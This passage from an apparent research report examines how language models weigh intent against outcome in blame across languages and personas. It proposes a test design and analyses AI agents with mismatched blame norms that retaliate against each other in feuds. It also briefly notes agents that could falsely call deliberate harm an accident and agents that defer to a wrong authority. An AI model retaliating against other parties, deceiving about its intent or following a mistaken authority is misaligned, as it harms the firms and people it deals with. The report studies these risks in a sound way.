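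Translation can also change how a model interprets the facts of a case. In one example from *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), a model accepted a trainer's need for rest as a good excuse in Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish but rejected it in Arabic. The Chinese and English answers treated overwork as a reason to excuse the trainer, while the Arabic answer treated the inability to continue as a reason not to. The Russian answer also accepted the excuse but described the trainer as inefficient. This is only one case, but it shows why different verdicts in different languages don't necessarily mean that the model weighs intent and outcome differently.

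The differences between languages also don't closely match conditions in the countries where people speak them. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compared ratings of the acceptability of various acts across nine languages, ranked from Danish to Bengali by a corruption index for the associated countries. Hindi prompts consistently produced the most permissive ratings, although Hindi did not have the worst corruption score.

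### Asking a model to answer as someone else

Researchers who want a model to represent a population usually ask it to play a member of that population. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) describes three common prompts. One asks for the answer of a typical human, as Tao and colleagues did in 2024, another asks for that of a typical person from a named country, and the third adds details such as age and education. The paper's own method turns the answers of individual World Values Survey participants into personas, then averages the model's responses over all the personas for a country.

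Personas can understate the differences between countries found in real surveys, which *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026) calls flattening, or exaggerate them, which it calls caricature. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) warns that personas may reproduce stereotypes and hide the variety of views within a group.

Models seem especially likely to caricature small societies. A model can learn how Americans argue about blame from a vast amount of their own writing, but it must learn about Yasawa largely from text by outsiders. Some of that text is about the experiments this report describes. A model told to answer as a Yasawan might therefore repeat the published conclusion that Yasawans focus on outcomes, without the details in the data that qualify it.

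These persona studies used surveys of values and attitudes, so they don't show how personas affect judgments of accidents. The evidence so far shows that changing the language can change a model's moral verdicts, but not that the verdicts move towards those of the language's speakers.

### Learning values from behaviour

A developer could try to avoid stereotypes by training a system on what people do instead of what others write about them. One method is inverse reinforcement learning, which uses a record of someone's choices to infer the goals, expressed as a reward function, that would make those choices sensible.

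Oliveira et al. (2023), in *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines*, applied this method to an online cooking game. Participants who identified as Latino or White could give onions to another player, and the researchers measured altruism by the number of onions shared per soup delivered. They used each group's choices to estimate how much its members valued helping. Altruism varied with context as well as culture. Participants who had received help from a computer-controlled player in one round were more altruistic in the next.

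The game was about generosity, and nobody had to judge an accident. A version about blame could let one player ruin another's soup, either deliberately or by slipping, and record how much the victim paid to punish the other player. But behaviour alone wouldn't reveal why people punished accidents. Someone who gives intent little weight might pay the same amount as someone who doubts the slip was real, and the algorithm could fit both explanations to their choices equally well. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need rounds in which the victim knows the other player slipped, and rounds in which an attempt at sabotage fails.

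### A direct test

McNamara and colleagues' Fijian experiment is the best basis for a test of language models, because it covers all four combinations of intent and outcome in three populations. It uses a version of the two-by-two design that most researchers in this area use (Nobes et al., 2023). The test stories would cover the same six kinds of offence in Fijian, Hindi and English. Each offence would have five versions: deliberate harm, an accident, a mistake of fact, a failed attempt and harmless conduct. With two wordings of each version, there would be 5 × 6 × 3 × 2 = 180 stories.

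The model would answer four questions about each story: how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved, how likely it is that the person meant the harm, and whether they should have taken more care. Each question would go in a separate conversation so that the model couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. This comes to 720 questions per model before any repeats, which would take little compute.

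Some choices in the design could easily produce a false result:

- **Translation.** *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) wrote its questions separately in each language instead of translating them. It produced four machine translations of every story and used two. An automatic check, which included translating them back, flagged 184 translations, and the researchers removed 71 after reading them. For Fijian, native speakers would have to do much more of this work.
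- **Familiar stories.** A model may have seen the published stories and their results during training. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that changing a few words could greatly alter people's moral ratings while hardly affecting the models'. For example, people thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightly convicted prisoners than of wrongly convicted ones, but the models largely rated the two campaigns as equally moral. New stories that differ only in whether the man knew whose bag it was would show whether a model notices the words that matter.
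- **Question wording.** PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes experiments in which rewording a yes-or-no question could reverse a model's advice. Rating scales avoid part of this problem, but researchers should also reverse the order of the scale.
- **Correlations.** Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's ratings correlated highly with those of 940 people but differed clearly from them in 52 of 60 situations. The test should therefore compare the size of the intent and outcome effects, which a high correlation can conceal.
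- **Repeated answers.** A thousand answers from one model don't amount to a thousand participants. The margin of error should depend mainly on how much the results vary between stories.

The researchers would run the test once with no persona and once with the model answering as a member of each population. They should vary how they introduce the persona, since *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a third-person description may make a model less likely to adopt it.

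The Fijian data are useful here because they contradict some obvious stereotypes.

| Persona | If the model matches the field data | If it follows a stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Yasawan | Intent matters about half as much as it does to North Americans, outcome matters somewhat more, and the model is unsure whether accidents were deliberate | Outcome matters more than it does to any other group, and the model is sure that the accidents were accidents |
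| Indo-Fijian | Intent matters more than it does to North Americans | Intent matters less, because Indo-Fijians depend heavily on their families |

A match with the published results wouldn't prove that the model had learned how these groups judge, since the paper might have been in its training data. Unpublished fieldwork would provide a fairer comparison.

The same stories could also help to show where a model's weighting of intent comes from. If a base model's answers reduced blame for accidents as much as its fine-tuned version's did, pretraining would be the likely source, provided the base model could answer the questions sensibly. Researchers could then fine-tune copies of one base model on ratings from Fijian and American raters, or on different written rules, and see whether the effect of intent changed.

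Without a persona, current models will probably give intent more weight than outcome in all three languages. No one has measured this, but there are two reasons to expect it. Much of the training text comes from societies where people readily excuse accidents, and the models in the kidney experiment made more allowance for unavoidable ignorance than people did. The strongest reason for doubt is the side-effect experiment, in which fine-tuned models rated harmful results as more intentional than helpful ones. If harm also leads current models to see accidents as more intentional, they could judge an accident harshly while giving intent a great deal of weight, and researchers could detect this only from answers to the separate question about intent.

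## Models and cases of agents with different blame norms meeting

Suppose two firms share a loading dock, and each has an AI agent that books time slots there. Agent A judges by intent and excuses accidents, while Agent B penalises anyone who causes a loss, whatever their intent. A fault in A's software deletes one of B's bookings, so B's firm loses 3 units of value while its lorry waits.

B responds by cancelling one of A's bookings, which costs A's firm 3 units. A's norm sets no penalty for an accident like the deletion, so A treats B's deliberate cancellation as an unprovoked attack and cancels another of B's bookings. B has now suffered a second loss, so it retaliates again. Each agent follows its own norm at every step. A may still blame B even if it knows that B's norm calls for the penalty, since none of the ten societies described earlier excused harm because of a sincere but different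 moral belief.

If a fault in B's software deletes one of A's bookings instead, A checks the logs, finds that it was an accident and does nothing, so no feud begins. But over time, A's firm bears the losses from B's accidents and also pays penalties for its own, which gives it a reason to make A less forgiving.

The roles reverse when an attempt to cause harm fails. Suppose B tries to sabotage one of A's bookings, the system rejects the request, and A penalises B for trying. Under B's norm, the attempt caused A no loss but the penalty caused B one, so B treats A as the aggressor.

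| Event | Both judge by intent | Both judge by outcome | A judges by intent, B by outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harms B by accident | B excuses it | A pays B | B penalises A, and A retaliates |
| B harms A by accident | A excuses it | B pays A | A excuses it |
| B tries to harm A and fails | A penalises B, and B accepts it | Nothing happens | A penalises B, and B retaliates |

Two outcome-based agents need to agree on when punishment ends, as well as on ignoring intent. A penalty is itself a loss, so if they answered every loss with a penalty, they would never stop. The table assumes they agree that a fixed payment settles the matter, much as the Suku had a fixed price for any homicide.

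### What one accident costs

Suppose the accident destroys 3 units, each act of retaliation destroys another 3, and every loss has an 80% chance of leading to one more. The expected total is:

3 + 3 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.8² + … = 3 / (1 − 0.8) = 15

The accident accounts for 3 of these units and the retaliation for the other 12. If the agents had agreed that whoever causes an accident pays 3, the payment would only move value from one firm to the other, and the total loss would stay at 3.

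These numbers are made up, and the expected total depends heavily on the chance of further retaliation. It is 6 units if the chance is 50% and 30 if it is 90%. The calculation also assumes that retaliation never escalates. If each loss were 10% bigger than the one before, the expected total would rise from 15 to 25 units. If each were 25% bigger, it would be infinite.

The calculation leaves out any benefits of retaliation, though fear of B's penalties might lead A's firm to fix its software. An agreed payment would give the firm a similar reason to fix it, without the feud. The calculation also assumes that the payment costs nothing to arrange and that both agents know who caused the accident.

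### Agents that punish a different norm

The closest formal work concerns norms for sharing gains rather than for blaming accidents. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that train separately and meet only after deployment. In one of its games, two players each choose between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach, one player gets 4 points and the other gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose different concerts, neither gets anything.

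In the game Bach or Stravinsky, two players do better by attending the same concert. Going to Bach together gives them the higher combined payoff, while going to Stravinsky together is better for the player who would get less at Bach. A reasonable developer could train an agent either to maximize the total or to favor the player who would get less, but agents trained on different principles may choose different concerts. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement. Separately trained agents did cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, which has only one obvious way to cooperate.

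Another of their games includes punishment. Two players move around a grid collecting coins. They can take a "cooperation" coin only together, and one player gains more from it than the other. Each player can also take a coin of its own colour alone. Agents that maximise the players' total gain always try to take the cooperation coin. Agents that also weigh inequality sometimes let the player who gains less take its own coin. Both kinds punish a partner that seems to defect, so they sometimes punished one that was only following the other principle.

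In the table, 0 means that cooperation broke down completely and 1 is the best possible result under one of the two principles.

| Pair of agents | Score |
|---|---|
| Both maximise the total | 0.82 |
| Both also care about inequality | 0.95 |
| One of each | 0.12 |
| One of each, in the opposite positions | 0.92 |

A likely reason for the gap between the mismatched pairs is that trouble starts only when the less favoured player claims an extra share and its partner treats the claim as defection. A less favoured player that cares only about the total never makes the claim. Similarly, in the loading dock case, an accident starts a feud only if A causes it.

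Stastny and colleagues also prove that, in some repeated games, mismatched agents can punish each other forever. Each agent in the proof follows its own norm until the other breaks that norm once, and from then on does whatever hurts the other most. This resembles the loading-dock calculation with the chance of further retaliation set at 100%.

The agents in these experiments were simple learning programs that knew exactly how much their partner gained or lost from every move. Real agents often wouldn't know this, which could lead to more misunderstandings, but language models could talk to each other, which might prevent some of them.

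### Experiments with language-model agents

Adapting agents to different local rules can make them worse at dealing with each other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes a driving test with two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The researchers fine-tuned one copy to follow the American rule of pulling over to the right for an ambulance, and the other an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. The pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

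This test was of a convention and did not involve blame. But a company that fine-tuned its agents to match each country's blame norms could face a similar problem, with fewer complaints within each country and more disputes between agents from different countries.

The drivers could solve their problem by talking if they had time. Both want the ambulance to get through, so neither gains by lying about which way they will turn. Talking is less reliable at the loading dock, because an agent that deleted a booking on purpose has a strong incentive to call it an accident.

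*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with openly incompatible norms. Three agents had to plan a cultural festival together. One represented an East Asian community and wanted a large performance at midday. Another represented a South Asian religious community and insisted on silence at midday and bare feet in sacred areas. The third represented a modern Western community and insisted on shoes for safety. After each of ten rounds, a fourth agent summarised their positions and scored from 0 to 10 how close they were to agreement.

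Only one of three runs reached a score of 8, and it didn't stay there consistently. The researchers then told the fourth agent to also suggest compromises, such as moving the performance or laying a floor safe for bare feet. In all three runs, the score then rose quickly and stayed above 8.

The improvement may look larger than it was, because the fourth agent scored agreement on compromises it had suggested. The prompts also gave the three agents conflicting demands, so the experiment doesn't show that models from different countries would make such demands unprompted. Like the driving test, the experiment didn't involve blame.

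*From Apology to Action* (2026) comes closer to the subject of blame, using repeated games to study whether language-model agents apologise after one of them has defected, and whether they cooperate afterwards. But defection is a choice, so an apology for it differs from an apology for an accident. A test of mismatched blame norms would need agents that weigh intent differently from each other, and some harms that the agent responsible plainly didn't choose.

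No published experiment appears to have tested how language models with different blame norms interact. *Multilingual Agent-Based World Modeling for Social Science* (2025) notes that most cross-cultural research on these models still studies one agent at a time.

An agent might also give up its blame norm instead of fighting over it. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) cites work by Baltaji and colleagues in which agents representing different countries debated each other and tended to conform under perceived peer pressure. If A and B behaved like this, the more insistent agent might get its way. That would prevent a feud, but one firm would be following a blame norm it had never chosen.

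### People who retaliate for an accident

B first responds to an accident by causing a loss itself. Fessler, Barrett and colleagues included a similar response in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (2015). They asked 237 adults to judge seven stories, including one about a man who strikes and injures a friend who had accidentally injured him. The participants lived in Yasawa, four other small-scale societies, the Ukrainian village of Storozhnitsa and urban California.

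Averaged over the seven stories, 95.2% of participants rated the act "bad" or "extremely bad". Even if everyone condemned the other six acts, which included rape and theft, at least 66% must have condemned the man who struck his friend. So most participants didn't think an accidental injury justified an injury in return.

B may therefore be a poor model of people who judge accidents harshly. They may want compensation, or a ruling from someone with authority, without approving of private revenge. But the figure combines all seven societies, so we can't tell from it what the Yasawans thought. Up to 80 people may not have condemned the blow, and they could include all 49 Yasawans in the sample. The story is also about friends, and people may tolerate revenge more readily between strangers.

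The participants judged only the man who retaliated, so their answers don't show what they would think of A's next move. People who condemn B's penalty might still want A to complain to the dock's manager rather than cancel another booking.

### The Hainan collision

On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter jet collided off the coast of China. *Collision with China* (Slingerland, Blanchard and Boyd-Judson, 2007) reports that China lost its pilot, Wang Wei, and the American plane made an emergency landing on Hainan Island without permission. The collision happened over international waters, but within China's exclusive economic zone, which extends 200 nautical miles from the coast.

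The two governments then argued about an apology while China held the 24 Americans. The Seattle Times' *How to say 'sorry' in China?* (2001) reports that within hours China demanded *daoqian*, an apology. Three days later, US Secretary of State Colin Powell expressed "regret" for the loss of the plane and its pilot. The usual Chinese translation of "regret" is *yihan*, which is much weaker than *daoqian*.

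A cultural explanation, of the kind Gries and Peng discussed in 2002, would be that the two sides expected different things of an apology. If Chinese observers thought the United States owed one because a man had died, and Americans thought an apology would admit fault, each side could have found the other unreasonable. China would then resemble B, and the United States would resemble A.

The political explanation is that both governments had a lot to lose. The Heritage Foundation's *Apologize?* (2001), an American commentary opposed to China's demand for an apology, argues that China wanted to humiliate the United States and perhaps force it to stop its surveillance flights. The Carnegie Council's *Should States Apologize?* asks whether security concerns justified the American refusal, and suggests that China may have seen the collision as another humiliation by the West. Either government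 could have taken the same position whatever its people thought about blame for accidents.

The two sides also disagreed about the facts. The Heritage commentary disputes China's claim that the American plane bumped into the fighter. If each government believed that the other's pilot had caused the collision, each could refuse to apologise even if they shared the same blame norm. Hainan is therefore weak evidence of a clash between blame norms. An accident with little political importance, and whose cause both sides agreed on, would be a stronger case.

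The argument over translation still matters for agents that deal with each other in several languages. An agent that writes only "sorry" could be expressing regret, admitting fault or offering to pay. Agents could avoid some misunderstandings by stating separately which of these they mean.

### Agreeing on a rule beforehand

A and B could agree in advance that whoever causes a loss pays for it. But they would have to negotiate this with each new partner, and accidents may be rare. If accidents happen in 1% of encounters and each would lead to 12 units of retaliation, the agreement prevents an average of 0.12 units per encounter. Negotiating it is worthwhile only if the time spent is a smaller loss than that. A default rule set by the dock's booking platform would probably take less effort.

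The firms may also disagree about which rule to choose. Suppose agent A causes ten accidents a year and agent B causes two, each costing the other firm 3 units. If both agents excuse accidents, A's firm loses 6 units a year and B's firm loses 30. If the firm whose agent causes an accident pays for it, these losses are swapped. The firm whose agent causes more accidents therefore has a selfish reason to favour excusing them, which makes the choice of rule a bargaining problem like those Stastny and colleagues studied.

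A stated agreement also does not guarantee that agents will understand it the same way or keep to it. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) gives examples from negotiations between language-model agents over resources. In one, the agents had incompatible information about what a project required, and each treated its own version as correct. In another, an agent announced a plan based on fibre but then committed mostly silicon, without renegotiating. Agents can sometimes fix such problems. In a third example, one agent corrected the other's mistake about a project, and the other immediately adopted the new plan.

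### Compensation without blame

A fixed payment can settle an accident without anyone having to judge intent. A's firm would pay 3 units and state that it was not admitting fault. This would give B the response its norm requires without giving A a punishment to resent. The Malagasy villagers similarly expected a neighbour to replace a broken bucket but did not treat her as a wrongdoer.

The main drawback is that a flat price also covers deliberate harm. If B's slot is worth 5 units to A, A can delete the booking on purpose, pay 3 and gain 2. The firms are better off in total, but B never agreed to sell. A flat payment between clans that can't agree on a killer's motives has the same weakness.

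The platform could charge more for repeated deletions, as the Enga village courts treat repeat offenders differently. An honest agent with faulty software would then also pay more, although its owner could avoid this by fixing the fault. The platform would need to check the size of each loss, since B would gain by exaggerating it.

### A shared adjudicator

A neutral adjudicator could decide whether a deletion was an accident and what should follow. Adjudication would use resources only when there was a dispute, whereas an agreement would have to be made before every encounter. With the made-up numbers for the loading dock, an adjudicator who stopped the retaliation before it began would be worth up to 12 units per accident.

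But agents may follow an adjudicator that is wrong. Huang and colleagues tested this in a medical setting, where one agent recommended the wrong treatment plan although another had already proposed the correct one. The final decision followed the wrong recommendation in all ten runs when the prompts presented the mistaken agent as an authority, and in none of the runs without that cue.

People don't always defer to an authority in this way. Fessler and colleagues asked participants to rate each act again after hearing that a local authority figure had said it was "not bad". The authority's opinion clearly softened judgments in only four of the seven societies, not including the Yasawans. An adjudicator's decision might therefore stop two agents from retaliating but leave their owners dissatisfied.

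The adjudicator also has to judge by some norm. Current language models probably give intent more weight than outcome, although nobody has measured this directly, so a language model may not be a neutral adjudicator. B's firm might find that it usually agrees with A.

### Learning the partner's norm

An agent could instead learn how its partner responds to accidents and adapt. Stastny and colleagues let some agents in the coin game follow either principle. Before punishing a partner, these agents checked whether it was following the other principle. The pairing that had scored 0.12 now scored 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which player could adapt.

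However, an adaptable agent can be exploited, because it ends up following the only principle its partner accepts. A firm might prefer a stubborn agent, but if every firm did, the mismatch would remain. In the loading dock example, if A learned to accept B's penalties without retaliating, each of A's accidents would destroy an average of 3 + 3 × 0.8 = 5.4 units instead of 15, but A's firm would bear every penalty.

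Small language models can learn some norms through repeated meetings. *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (Liu, Reichart and Korhonen, 2026) tested six such models on etiquette from China, France, Japan, New Zealand and Saudi Arabia. A larger model played a local person who would grant a request only if the smaller model followed an unstated custom. After each meeting, the smaller model received a score of −1, 0 or 1 for how well it had followed local norms, and wrote down what it had learned to use next time.

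These notes improved the average scores of all six models. The best model's average rose from 0.13 to 0.34, which still allows for many mistakes. Most of the improvement came by the second meeting, and a third meeting didn't reliably add more. Scores were lowest for China and Japan. In a test of 15 scenarios with invented customs, such as showing special respect to children instead of elders, notes raised one model's average from −0.42 to −0.03. This suggests that a model can begin to learn a norm that is rare in its training data, but the test was too small to show how well.

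A blame norm would probably be harder to learn than etiquette. The models in this experiment received a score after every meeting, but an agent learns how its partner treats accidents only when one happens, and by then a feud may already have begun. The models also seemed to have more trouble acting on norms than inferring them, so A might work out that B expects payment and still not offer it.

Even if A correctly predicts that B will penalise an accident, it may not know whether B gives intent little weight or doubts that the harm was accidental. Evidence of the software fault would help only if B was in doubt, as with the man who could produce his own, identical bag. If B gives intent little weight, A would have to offer payment or accept the loss. B would have little reason to trust logs that A could edit, so the dock's platform should keep them.
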